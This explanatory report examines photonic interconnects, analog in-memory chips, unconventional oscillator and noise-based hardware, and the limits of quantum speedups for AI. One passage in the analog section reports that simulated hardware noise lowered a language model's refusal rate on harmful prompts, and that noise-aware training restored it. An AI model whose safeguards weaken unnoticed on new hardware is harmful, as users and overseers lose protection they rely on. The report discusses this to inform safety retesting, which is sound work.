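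Light also offers more ways to raise bandwidth, such as adding fibers or sending more colors through each one. In March, Lightmatter (2026) announced samples of a component that sends 1.6 terabits a second through one fiber using 16 colors. *Towards Terabit/λ/s Multidimensional Silicon Photonic Engine* (2026) describes a laboratory chip that exceeds 1.8 terabits a second on a single color by sending several light patterns and polarizations through the fiber at once.

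The third gain is the energy saved by co-packaged optics. Conventional systems convert electrical signals into light in a module at the front of the machine, called a pluggable transceiver. The signal crosses 15 to 30 centimeters of circuit board to reach the module, which distorts it, so the module contains a processor that repairs the signal and uses a lot of power. Co-packaged optics puts the converting parts beside the chip, so it doesn't need that processor.

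Patel and colleagues estimate that a transceiver uses 16 to 17 watts to carry 800 gigabits a second, while the co-packaged parts in an Nvidia switch use 4 to 5 watts. That lowers the energy used from about 20 picojoules per bit to between 5 and 6. They also cite similar figures from Meta for a Broadcom switch, where the transceiver uses 15 watts and the co-packaged version uses 5.4.

### How much a data center saves

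The percentage saving is considerably smaller when the GPUs' power is included. Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would draw 435 megawatts, of which the optical transceivers account for 17. Even transceivers that used no power would save less than 4%. The table gives the savings Patel and colleagues modeled for co-packaged optics in the scale-out network.

| Network design | Network power | Total cluster power | Network cost | Total cluster cost |
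|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of switches | 23% less | 2% less | 31% less | 3% less |
| Two layers of switches | 48% less | 4% less | 46% less | up to 7% less |

Removing a layer of switches saves more than changing the optics alone. In a layered network, each lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the layer above. With k ports per switch and L layers, the network can connect at most

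GPUs = 2 × (k/2)^L

Nvidia's largest co-packaged switch has 512 ports, so operators can connect 131,072 GPUs with only two layers of switches. Two layers of 128-port switches can connect 8,192. Part of the saving in the second row therefore comes from having more ports, which conventional switches can also offer to some extent.

These small totals help explain why Patel and colleagues, writing in January 2026, expected cloud companies to adopt co-packaged scale-out switches slowly. Operators can easily replace a broken transceiver and buy one from many suppliers. Co-packaged parts are harder to service and tie the buyer to the switch maker.

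### What is on sale in 2026

Nvidia announced in August that its Spectrum-X photonic switches were in full production. Nvidia claims that they make the network five times more power-efficient than pluggable optics, according to 张's *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！*. The modeled savings of 23% and 48% would make the whole network only 1.3 and 1.9 times more efficient, so Nvidia's figure probably covers the optical parts alone. Broadcom is still making limited shipments of its 51.2-terabit Bailly switch, according to TrendForce analysts cited in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. The analysts warn that manufacturing yields and packaging capacity could hold the market back.

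The best evidence from a working installation comes from Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. On 16 November 2026, it announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in Quebec with co-packaged switches, which it called the first large-scale deployment of the technology. In its benchmarks, the new switches had the same throughput as conventional ones, while delays were 3.8% shorter within a rack and 10.1% shorter across the largest group of machines it tested. The announcement includes no measured power saving.

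Reliability may matter more to Lambda's customers than speed or power. One failed link can stop a training run that uses thousands of GPUs, and the developer then has to restart from the last saved copy. Lambda's co-packaged optics ran at a median temperature of 36°C, compared with 51°C for pluggable ones, and Nvidia claims up to 15 times higher reliability. The training time saved would depend on how often failed links stop runs today, a figure the announcement doesn't include.

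Lightmatter's Passage products are at an earlier stage. The Passage M1000 is a large slab of silicon that sits underneath processors and carries 114 terabits a second over 256 fibers. Evertiq's *Lightmatter’s photonic superchip advances interconnect innovation* (2025) describes it as a reference platform that customers can use as a starting point for their own designs. In October 2026, Lightmatter showed a 204.8-terabit switch, built with the manufacturer Flex to validate production, and a prototype server that connects accelerators with light instead of copper.

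Lightmatter had a photonic processor to sell but chose to concentrate on links between chips. Its founder, Harris, says that moving data now takes at least as much time and energy as calculating. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but because Lightmatter could have concentrated on its processor instead, its choice is evidence about which product data centers will buy first. It is weaker evidence about the long-term limits of photonic processors, which Lumai and Lightelligence are still developing.

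### Switches that steer light

An ordinary network switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data and turns the packet back into light to send it on. An optical circuit switch instead steers the light itself from one fiber to another. This saves the energy of conversion, but the switch can't read addresses and takes milliseconds to change a connection. It therefore suits training, where the same groups of GPUs exchange data in the same pattern for long periods.

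Google has used such switches at scale. *PsiQuantum Built a Quantum Computer. Its First Product Is a Data-Center Switch* (2026), from the investment blog Nexithon Technologies, reports that Google's 136-port Palomar switches run in its Jupiter data-center network. Google reported that, over Jupiter's development, speed and capacity rose fivefold, capital spending fell 30% and power consumption fell 41%. These results come from live traffic, so they are stronger evidence than a model. But the redesign also introduced new control software, so the switches account for only part of the gains. The 41% also applies only to the network. If the network used 9% of total power, as in Patel and colleagues' three-layer cluster, the whole data center would save less than 4%.

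PsiQuantum, which is building a quantum computer that uses light, has adapted its components for the same market. On 28 October 2026, it presented a switch with eight inputs and eight outputs that changes connections in under 3 milliseconds. The switch loses 1.2 decibels, so about three-quarters of the light gets through. Low loss matters even more in the company's main work, because a photonic quantum computer loses information whenever it loses a photon.

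Google's switches use mirrors, while PsiQuantum's is a chip with no moving parts (Downing, 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*). The chip loses little light, but this may not hold for larger versions. In one common layout for switches on a chip, light passes through 5 stages in a switch with 8 ports and 13 in one with 128, and it loses some strength at each stage. PsiQuantum is sending samples to selected customers and plans to announce products in the coming months. Investors are interested in the wider field too, and the backers of Salience Labs, another switch maker, include AMD's and Intel's investment arms (Stanciuc, 2026, *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California*).

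### The 100-fold speedup from Peking University

A much larger claim appeared in the *South China Morning Post* in July. Zhang (2026), in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, reported that researchers at Peking University had made AI inference more than 100 times faster with one-ninth of the usual computing resources. The computing chips were electronic, and only the links between them were optical.

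In *On-chip large-scale all-optical interconnect…*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an optical switch to connect five FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture. Each FPGA ran one layer of a five-layer network that removes noise from 32 × 32 pixel images. When an FPGA finished a group of ten images, it passed the results through the switch to the next FPGA and started on another group, so all five could work at once. The FPGAs processed 1,000 images in 105 microseconds. A single GPU took 15,643 microseconds, about 149 times as long, although its peak speed was almost nine times that of the five FPGAs combined.

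The network had only about 125 weights, in one 5 × 5 grid per layer, compared with 70 billion in LLaMA-3 70B. Processing all the images took 196 million operations, which the GPU could have done in 12 microseconds at its peak speed. So it spent more than 99.9% of the time on something other than arithmetic.

Tao and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the memory wall, because the GPU had to store each layer's results in external memory and fetch them again, but this can explain only a small part of it. The results for 1,000 images come to about 4 megabytes per layer. A GPU that moves 200 gigabytes a second could write and reread them for all five layers in 0.2 milliseconds, about 1% of the time the GPU took. A likelier cause is the fixed time needed to start each of many small jobs. If the GPU also handled ten images at a time, it had to start 500 jobs, and 31 microseconds for each would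 account for the GPU's entire time. Large models give a GPU far more work per job, so the time spent starting jobs matters much less for them.

The experiment also changed the chips and the links together. Isolating the effect of light would have required comparing the same five FPGAs with optical and electrical links. Each link carried about 312 gigabits a second, which copper can manage over a meter or two. The optical system transmitted the data without errors and kept the FPGAs at 94.7% of their peak speed. That could be valuable where a small network has to react within microseconds, but it is not evidence that optical links would speed up a large language model 100-fold.

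### A step change or the next stage of the trend?

On present evidence, optical links help keep the existing trend going. Savings of a few percent in power and cost are useful in a cluster that draws hundreds of megawatts, but they are far too small to count as a step change. Copper bandwidth is also still growing. Nvidia's Rubin generation doubles the copper bandwidth of each GPU to 14.4 terabits a second, and Patel and colleagues expect the company to keep copper in its scale-up networks into 2027 and 2028. They think each further doubling will be harder and that co-packaged optics will provide most of the growth in scale-up bandwidth later in the decade, which would mainly prevent a slowdown.

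Light could bring a larger gain if it allows thousands of GPUs to work together as closely as 72 do now. In 2025, Lightmatter claimed that its Passage L200 would make training advanced models up to eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, faster links alone can produce an eightfold gain only if GPUs currently spend at least seven-eighths of the training time waiting for data. If they calculate for 40% of the time, even instant links would make training at most 2.5 times faster. Developers have adapted models to new hardware before, and they might gain more by designing models that exchange far more data than today's networks allow. Lightmatter's announcement includes no measured training time, and Lambda's benchmarks could not test the claim because they left the scale-up network unchanged.

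## Can analog electronic chips do better?

Analog in-memory computing uses electric currents to do arithmetic inside the memory cells that hold the weights. Because the weights stay in place, the chip avoids much of the memory wall. This helps most when a language model generates its answer one token at a time, the task that suits photonic processors least.

### Multiplying with Ohm's law

An analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The devices sit at the crossings of a grid of wires. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input into a voltage on one row. By Ohm's law, the current through a device equals its conductance times the voltage, so each device multiplies a weight by an input. The currents in a column flow into the same wire, where they add up by Kirchhoff's current law. An analog-to-digital converter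 (ADC) at the end of the column turns the sum into a digital number.

Suppose the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The devices in the first column have conductances of 30 and 10 microsiemens, and those in the second have 20 and 40. The currents, in microamperes, are

I_1 = 30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 7

I_2 = 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 8

The grid has multiplied a vector by a 2 × 2 matrix in one step, and a 512 × 512 grid would also need only one step.

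Now suppose every conductance is wrong by 5%. If all four are too high, both currents are 5% too high, at 7.35 and 8.4. If the first conductance in each column is too high and the second too low, the errors partly cancel, and the currents are 7.25 and 8.

Negative weights make the problem worse. A conductance can't be negative, so chips commonly use two columns for each output and subtract one current from the other. If the columns in the example form such a pair, the correct answer is 7 − 8 = −1, but the second set of errors gives 7.25 − 8 = −0.75. A 5% error in each device becomes a 25% error in the result. A larger grid doesn't fix this, because its positive and negative products cancel more fully along with its random errors.

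### Where the energy saving comes from

IBM and the memory maker Micron have built the densest analog chip of this kind so far. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, bonded a logic chip to a wafer of 3D NAND flash, the many-layered memory in phones and solid-state drives. They measured up to 4.2 TOPS per watt, or about 0.48 picojoules per MAC. Nvidia's rating for its H200 GPU works out to 0.35 picojoules per MAC, so the analog arithmetic uses no less energy than a GPU's.

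The analog chip saves energy by not fetching the weights from memory. LLaMA-3 70B needs 70 billion MACs for each token, which would take about 0.03 joules at the analog chip's efficiency. A 700-watt GPU that spends 0.035 seconds reading the weights uses up to 25 joules, roughly 700 times as much. But that comparison is for a single user. If about a thousand users shared each fetch, the GPU could approach its rated speed and use about 0.025 joules per token, slightly less than the analog chip. Real services fall between these cases, partly because every user's key-value cache takes up memory. A claimed saving over GPUs therefore means little without the number of users. These figures also leave out attention, which most analog designs compute with digital circuits.

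Mixture-of-experts models could suit analog chips especially well. They use only a few of their sub-networks, or experts, for each token, but the system has to keep all of them in memory, and flash can hold idle weights without power. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 3D analog memory could run such models with up to a thousand times the energy efficiency of GPUs. That gain is plausible when the comparison is with a GPU serving few users, but much less so when it is with a busy one.

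Digital chips can also compute inside memory. Narayanan and colleagues compare their chip with a 2026 digital chip that reaches 62.84 TOPS per watt with 8-bit weights, about 15 times the efficiency of their own. However, the digital chip holds only about 130,000 weights, and its efficiency figure excludes the energy for loading new ones. The stronger argument for analog memory is that it can hold many more weights in the same area.

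### Noise, drift and converters

Several things push a conductance away from its intended value. The chip programs a device by repeatedly adjusting its conductance towards a target and reading the result, which always leaves some error. Each later reading adds random noise. In phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the structure of a small piece of material, the conductance also drifts downwards over time. Voltage lost along the wires adds more error.

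Designers therefore settle for coarse weights. Narayanan and colleagues programmed their flash cells to 16 levels, or 4 bits, and the measured errors corresponded to 3 to 4 bits of precision. IBM's *Phase change memory based hardware accelerators for deep neural networks* argues that this precision is enough, because most networks need only about 4 bits per weight.

Converters are as much of a problem here as in photonics, since the resources they need rise exponentially with precision. The flash chip's ADCs count how many times the current from a column fills a small capacitor. The chip applies each 8-bit input in several slices, and any charge left in the capacitor at the end of a slice normally goes uncounted. Keeping that charge for the next slice made the results noticeably more accurate. Running the calculation faster made them less accurate, and the chip was most efficient at 360 nanoseconds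 per matrix multiplication.

### What has run on real chips

The largest network that IBM has run on analog chips recognizes speech. Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) stored its 45 million weights in more than 140 million phase-change devices on five chips (*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*). The chips had no digital cores for the rest of the computation, so the researchers ran some of it off the chips.

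IBM has also run a small transformer. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025) describes a language model whose 12 layers share the same 7.1 million weights, which allowed all the weights to fit on one chip. Its average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below that of the digital version. Drift would have lowered accuracy by roughly another 5% over 30 days, but recalibration kept this further loss below 1%. The tasks require the model to classify text, such as by judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not to write any.

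Narayanan and colleagues ran an image classifier with 11 million weights, using the flash chip for the matrix multiplication and software for everything else. Analog errors reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.4% to 96.0% when it sorted pictures into 10 categories. The same errors reduced accuracy more on the harder task of sorting pictures into 100 categories, from 79.8% to 76.6%.

All these networks are far smaller than current language models. At the density of IBM's 2023 speech chip, LLaMA-3 70B would take up about a square meter of silicon. The flash chip holds 4.8 million weights per square millimeter, so the same model would need about 14,000 square millimeters, the area of some 17 large GPU chips. That area could shrink further, because the drivers, converters and control circuits take up about 20 times as much space as the memory. The memory cells for all 70 billion weights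 would fit in the area of a single GPU chip. But the circuits can use only one of the 48 memory layers at a time, so adding layers increases capacity but not speed.

Companies are starting with small devices. TetraMem's MLX300 will hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights for audio, vision and small language models, according to Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*. TetraMem has sent the design for manufacture and is targeting 50 to 80 TOPS per watt. EnCharge is targeting 200 TOPS at 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS per watt, for its EN100, which comes on a card small enough for a laptop (Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*). That target is about four times the H200's rating.

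### Larger language models in simulation

Researchers estimate how larger models would perform on analog chips by running them on GPUs and adding errors measured on analog chips. Büchel and colleagues did this with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, using errors measured on a 64-core IBM phase-change chip. Phi-3-mini's average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.0% to 62.0%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, fell from 79.9% to 58.5%.

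The team then trained the models to tolerate errors. The original model generated 20 billion tokens of text, and a copy learned to match its predictions on that text while software added random errors to the copy's weights. The researchers also clipped the largest weights so that the remaining ones could use more of each device's range. Training Phi-3-mini this way took about 230 hours on 96 older GPUs. With the chip's errors, the new version averaged 66.2% and scored 71.4% on GSM8K, recovering about half of the average loss and somewhat more of the loss on math.

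The same version averaged 66.6% when rounded to 4 bits for an ordinary digital chip. At this accuracy, analog chips are therefore competing with 4-bit digital chips, which use much less energy than the 16-bit hardware that ran the original model.

Errors also made the original Phi-3-mini less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In one safety test, it refused 82% of harmful prompts without errors and about 73% with them. The version trained for analog hardware refused about 81% despite the errors. A developer who tests a model on GPUs and then runs it on analog chips would need to repeat the safety tests.

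The errors differ between chips, so a network tuned to one chip may do worse on another. Büchel and colleagues therefore trained with generic random errors. The problem is related to Geoffrey Hinton's argument about models tied to one device.

Long answers are riskier because a model that writes token by token can't go back and correct a mistake. If errors changed one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change, and every later token would build on it. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, propose using diffusion language models, which can correct earlier errors as they refine a draft. In their simulations, more rounds of revision shrank the gap between noisy and error-free hardware, but those rounds take time and energy, which offsets part of the saving. Büchel and colleagues found that generating many answers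 and choosing the best also narrows the gap, by 3.6 percentage points for the Llama model on a set of harder math problems.

### Attention with stored charge

Attention needs memory that the chip can rewrite constantly, since each new token adds a key and a value to the cache. Flash and phase-change memory wear out and are slow to write. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature Computational Science*) instead uses gain cells, which store a number as charge on a capacitor. A separate transistor produces a current that depends on the charge, so the chip can read the number without erasing it.

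For each new token, the design writes the key and value into two arrays of cells. It sends the query into the first array as pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds, with longer pulses for larger numbers. The cells multiply, each column adds up the results, and a circuit converts each total into a new pulse, which goes into the array of values without passing through an ADC. The circuit can't easily perform softmax, the function that normally turns the totals into shares of attention, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler function that sets negative totals to zero. They also stored keys and values at 3 bits and limited attention to the latest 1,024 tokens.

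After further training to suit these constraints, the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, performed about as well as the original on most benchmarks, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of long passages fell from 32.6% to 27.9%.

Using circuit simulations, Leroux and colleagues calculate that attention would be 300 times faster than on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, and use 90,000 times less energy. These figures cover attention alone and depend on the GPU having a very small workload. The cache for 1,024 tokens takes up about 3 megabytes in one layer, which the GPU can read in about 3 microseconds, but a 300-fold speedup implies that the GPU took about 20. Most of that time probably went on starting small jobs, as in the Peking University experiment with optical links. A GPU that served many users together would waste much less energy.

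The simulated cells also leak charge, losing most of it within about 5 milliseconds in ordinary silicon. At the design's full speed, GPT-2 could write 1,024 tokens in under a millisecond, but a complete system would run more slowly. Newer oxide transistors can hold a value for several seconds, and the researchers assume these transistors when estimating the chip's size. Wear is much less of a worry because gain cells have high endurance.

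### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft's machine combines light with analog electronics. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, built it from 16 tiny lights, a panel of pixels that dim the light according to the weights, and 16 detectors. Electronics process the detectors' signals and feed them back to the lights about every 20 nanoseconds, without any digital conversion. In simplified form, each trip around the loop calculates

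new state = α × state + β × W × tanh(state) + input

where the state is a list of 16 numbers, W is the matrix of weights, α and β are fixed numbers, and tanh is a function that squeezes large values into the range from −1 to 1. The loop repeats until the state stops changing, and the final state gives the answer. A small disturbance along the way does little harm because the next trips pull the state back towards the same answer.

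The hardware handles 256 weights at a time, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. It classified handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and its labels matched those of a digital simulation 99.8% of the time. For these tasks, though, a digital layer first reduced each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers. That layer had 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the optical part.

Kalinin and colleagues project that a larger version would reach 500 TOPS per watt, more than 100 times the figure for a GPU. It would hold 100 million weights in 25 modules, each about 4 centimeters across, and draw 800 watts. LLaMA-3 70B would need about 17,500 such modules at the same density, and it doesn't settle into a steady state. The machine would suit models that do, whose repeated calculations on the same weights are demanding for digital chips. Researchers have built language models of this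 type with billions of weights, so the idea is reasonable, but nobody has shown that they can replace the leading transformers.

### Training on analog hardware

| Hardware | Network | Weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrogio and colleagues | Speech recognition | 45 million | Measured on five chips |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Image classification | 11 million | Measured, with other steps in software |
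| IBM's ALBERT chip | Text classification | 7.1 million | Measured |
| Kalinin and colleagues | Small images | 256 to 4,096 | Measured, with digital first and last layers |
| Büchel and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | Simulated with measured errors |
| Leroux and colleagues | GPT-2 | 124 million | Simulated, with analog attention only |

Researchers trained all these networks on digital hardware. Training on the analog chip itself would face the same obstacles as training with light. Constant rewriting wears out many kinds of memory, and rounding erases small adjustments, especially when a weight has only 16 levels.

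A more modest option is to leave the main weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) does this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, two matrices 16 numbers wide together have about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million. The method saves up small adjustments until they are large enough to write into a device. It improved training under noisy arithmetic for models with up to 8 billion weights, but it only adapts a model already trained elsewhere.

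The Chinese company Anatrix has built a chip for another part of training. Its AX100 solves matrix equations, finding an unknown vector x from the matrix A and the result A·x. It represents the equation as a circuit and reads the answer once the currents settle, in under 100 nanoseconds (Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026)). Solving such equations lets a training program account for how the slope of the error changes, and so choose better adjustments. Ordinary chips can do this too, but it usually takes too much computation for large models.

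Anatrix claims that the method cut the compute needed to update the weights by 92% in one model and 56% in another. Those models had 2.93 million and 2.72 million weights, according to the trade site RFID世界网, while LLaMA-3 70B has more than 20,000 times as many. Running the network forwards and backwards also normally takes most of the compute in training a large model, so by Amdahl's law, making updates more efficient can save at most the share of compute that updates use.

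### Chips that put noise to use

Some companies treat noise as a resource. Generative AI has to draw random samples, for example to pick one of several plausible next words or pictures, and an ordinary chip has to calculate its random numbers. Extropic builds circuits in which the natural jitter of electrons flips a bit between 0 and 1, with a voltage setting the odds. With a setting of h, the probability of a 1 is

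p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

so h = 0 gives 50% and h = 2 gives 88%. When many such bits influence one another's settings, the pattern they settle into is a random sample from a distribution that the connections define. In 2025, Extropic's researchers projected that the approach could match GPUs on a simple image benchmark with about 10,000 times less energy. The benchmark's images are small and the projection rests on a model of future hardware, so it is a long way from a result on language.

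Normal Computing uses the jitter for arithmetic. Its researchers connected eight noisy circuits so that the connections represented an 8 × 8 matrix, then measured how strongly the voltages fluctuated together. Averaging those measurements over time gives the inverse of the matrix, and greater precision requires averaging for longer. The company finished designing a first chip, the CN101, in 2025.

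### Brain-inspired chips

Intel's Hala Point and IBM's NorthPole take ideas from the brain but calculate digitally, so they avoid analog errors. Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons spread across 1,152 chips. Each neuron sends a signal only when there is new information to pass on, which saves energy if most neurons are inactive most of the time. In standard transformers, nearly all units are active, so developers have to redesign a model to benefit. Hala Point's chips can adjust their own connections as they run, but researchers have used this ability mainly to train small networks.

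NorthPole places small blocks of memory beside its computing units and uses no external memory. In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards and reported less than a millisecond per token. This model is much larger than any in the table's measured rows, and the result shows that digital chips can also get around the memory wall. But each chip has only about 224 megabytes of memory, so LLaMA-3 70B would need about 160 chips even at 4 bits per weight. Büchel and colleagues also criticize several digital inference chips for their limited memory, and Patel and Singh conclude that brain-inspired chips are not yet ready for production use with the largest models.

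### Unconventional AI's oscillators

The startup Unconventional AI has attracted far more money than its results so far explain. Naveen Rao, who previously led AI at the software company Databricks, runs it. It raised $475 million in December 2025 from investors including Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026). In June 2026, it released Un-0, a model that generates images with a population of oscillators.

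Each oscillator repeats a cycle, and its phase is its position in that cycle. In the Kuramoto model, on which Un-0 builds, the phase θ_i of one oscillator changes at the rate

ω_i + Σ_j K_ij × sin(θ_j − θ_i)

where ω_i is its natural speed and K_ij is the strength of the pull from oscillator j. With positive connections, an oscillator speeds up when the others are slightly ahead and slows down when they are slightly behind. Un-0 starts from random phases, lets the oscillators influence one another, and then decodes the final phases into a picture. The model card for Unconventional's *Un-0* lists two versions, which produce images of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels.

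An ordinary computer has to calculate this motion in many small steps, whereas physical oscillators would produce it directly. Rao says the approach could cut AI's power use by a factor of a thousand. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* reported at the release that the hardware did not yet exist, so Un-0 ran as a software simulation. The simulation is good evidence that coupled oscillators can generate small images. The actual power savings will depend on the chip, including how much energy it needs to set the connections and turn the phases into digital pictures.

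## What can a quantum computer speed up, and at what cost?

Unlike photonic and analog chips, a quantum computer can beat a GPU only by taking far fewer steps. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, considers it unlikely that quantum hardware will ever perform basic operations as fast as ordinary chips.

### Why a quantum computer doesn't try every answer

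A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum equivalent, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives a 0 or a 1, and the probability of each is the square of its amplitude. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 0 in 36% of cases and 1 in 64%. The qubit is in a superposition when neither amplitude is zero. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative.

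Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Forty qubits therefore have about a trillion, and a single operation can change all of them. But a measurement gives only one of the trillion 40-bit strings and destroys the superposition. If all the amplitudes are equal, the result is a random guess. Contrary to a popular idea, a quantum computer therefore can't try every answer at once and read off the best one.

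A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes interfere before the measurement, so that those of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Light waves do much the same in the interferometers of a photonic processor. The standard example is the search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. Suppose one of four keys opens a lock. The algorithm starts by giving every key an amplitude of 0.5. A circuit that recognizes the right key then flips the sign of that key's amplitude:

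0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5

The average is now 0.25. The next operation reflects every amplitude a about the average, replacing it with 2 × 0.25 − a:

0, 0, 1, 0

A measurement now gives the right key with certainty after a single check, whereas someone trying the keys one by one may need three.

With N candidates, each round adds at most about 2/√N to the right answer's amplitude, so the algorithm needs about (π/4) × √N rounds. For a trillion candidates, that is about 785,000 rounds. Running more rounds than that makes the amplitude shrink again. In the 1990s, Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better when checking candidates is the only way to find the answer.

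### Exponential and quadratic speedups

Larger speedups depend on structure in the problem. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers by finding the length of a repeating pattern, which quantum interference reveals efficiently. Quantum computers are also well suited to simulating molecules and materials. An exact description of n interacting particles with two states each can take 2ⁿ numbers on an ordinary computer, but only n qubits on a quantum one. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that a quantum computer would be faster than an ordinary one at simulating how certain materials change over time once the model has more than a few tens of sites.

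Both speedups are exponential, or nearly so, compared with the best known methods for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that better ordinary methods don't exist. As *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) explains, the case for Shor's algorithm rests partly on the long failure to find a fast way of factoring on ordinary computers.

The speedup is much smaller for most other problems. Grover's method and its relatives give a quadratic speedup for search, many kinds of optimization, and estimating averages by random sampling. A few algorithms do better. One finds a hidden signal in a large, noisy table of numbers with a quartic speedup, meaning that M quantum steps replace M⁴ ordinary ones.

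Some speedups also disappear once the computer has to load its data. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Hoefler, Häner and Troyer assume that a future quantum computer could read a billion bits a second, 1/10,000 of a GPU's rate. They therefore expect practical gains only on problems that need a lot of calculation on little data. At the assumed rate, reading the weights of LLaMA-3 70B once would take 19 minutes, compared with about 0.1 seconds on the GPU.

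Their survey is also relevant to Mazeika's question of whether exponential speedups extend to complex systems in general. It lists weather, climate and turbulent flow among the problems where current quantum algorithms won't give a practical advantage in the foreseeable future.

### How error correction works, and why it is slow

On good machines, roughly one in a thousand two-qubit operations goes wrong, while useful algorithms need millions or billions of them. Engineers can't protect a qubit by keeping spare copies, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. They also can't measure the qubit directly to check it, because that would destroy the superposition.

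Quantum error correction spreads one logical qubit across several physical qubits and measures only whether groups of them agree. The simplest code uses 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. One check compares the left qubit with the middle one, and another compares the middle with the right. If both checks find a mismatch, the middle qubit has flipped. The checks locate the error without revealing whether the logical qubit is 0 or 1, so the superposition survives. Real codes also check for errors in the signs of the amplitudes. A program called the decoder runs on an ordinary computer and works out which errors most likely caused the results.

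The strength of a code depends on its distance, d, which is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any check noticing. The code can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors at once. If p is the physical error rate and p_th is a threshold that depends on the code and the hardware, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

When the physical error rate p is a tenth of the threshold, raising the code distance by 2 makes logical errors ten times rarer. Above the threshold, a bigger code makes logical errors more common, because the extra qubits add more errors than the code can remove.

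Error correction takes time, because the checks themselves can go wrong and the computer has to repeat them many times during one logical operation. Some gates also need special preparation. Clifford gates are fairly easy to perform on logical qubits, but an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that has only Clifford gates. A quantum computer therefore needs other gates too, such as T gates or Toffoli gates, which can carry out the logic of ordinary programs. In most codes, each of these gates uses up an auxiliary "magic state", which the computer has to prepare by purifying several noisy copies.

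In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google (2020) estimated how long a Toffoli gate, a basic logic operation, takes on superconducting qubits like those Google builds. The gate takes about 5.5 × d rounds of error checks, where d is the distance of the error-correcting code. With a distance of 30 and one microsecond per round, that is about 170 microseconds. An ordinary chip performs a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond.

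### When does a quantum search break even?

Suppose each round of Grover's algorithm takes 10⁻² seconds, roughly the time needed for 60 Toffoli gates, and an ordinary processor checks a candidate in 10⁻⁹ seconds. If the quantum computer needs M steps, the processor needs about M². They finish together when

M × 10⁻² = M² × 10⁻⁹

which gives M = 10⁷. The quantum computer then runs for 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, and the search covers 10¹⁴ candidates. On any smaller search, the ordinary processor wins.

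That calculation assumes only one processor, but searches are easy to divide. A million processors can each take a millionth of the candidates and finish in a millionth of the time. The quantum computer then needs 10¹³ steps to match them, which takes 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years.

Adding quantum computers speeds up a Grover search much less than adding classical computers speeds up a classical one. If p quantum computers share N candidates, each searches N/p of them, which takes about √(N/p) steps instead of √N. The search is therefore only √p times faster, so 100 machines finish ten times faster than one. Grover's algorithm gets its advantage by building up the correct candidate's amplitude over a long, unbroken run, and dividing the work replaces that run with many shorter ones.

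If t_Q and t_C are the times for a quantum and an ordinary step, and p quantum computers compete with P ordinary processors, then

break-even time = t_Q² × P / (t_C × p)

If a million quantum computers were compared with a million processors, the figure would return to 28 hours. But Babbush and colleagues expect a single error-corrected quantum computer to need thousands of ordinary processors just for decoding, and its owner could use those processors for the search instead.

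The formula also contains the square of t_Q, so a quantum computer that is ten times faster breaks even 100 times sooner. Estimates of when quadratic speedups become useful therefore depend heavily on the assumed hardware speed.

### Estimates for real problems

In the most favorable case Babbush and colleagues considered, each step takes a quantum computer 100 Toffoli gates and an ordinary processor core 33 nanoseconds. The quantum computer overtakes one core after 2.4 hours, but needs about a year to overtake 3,000 cores.

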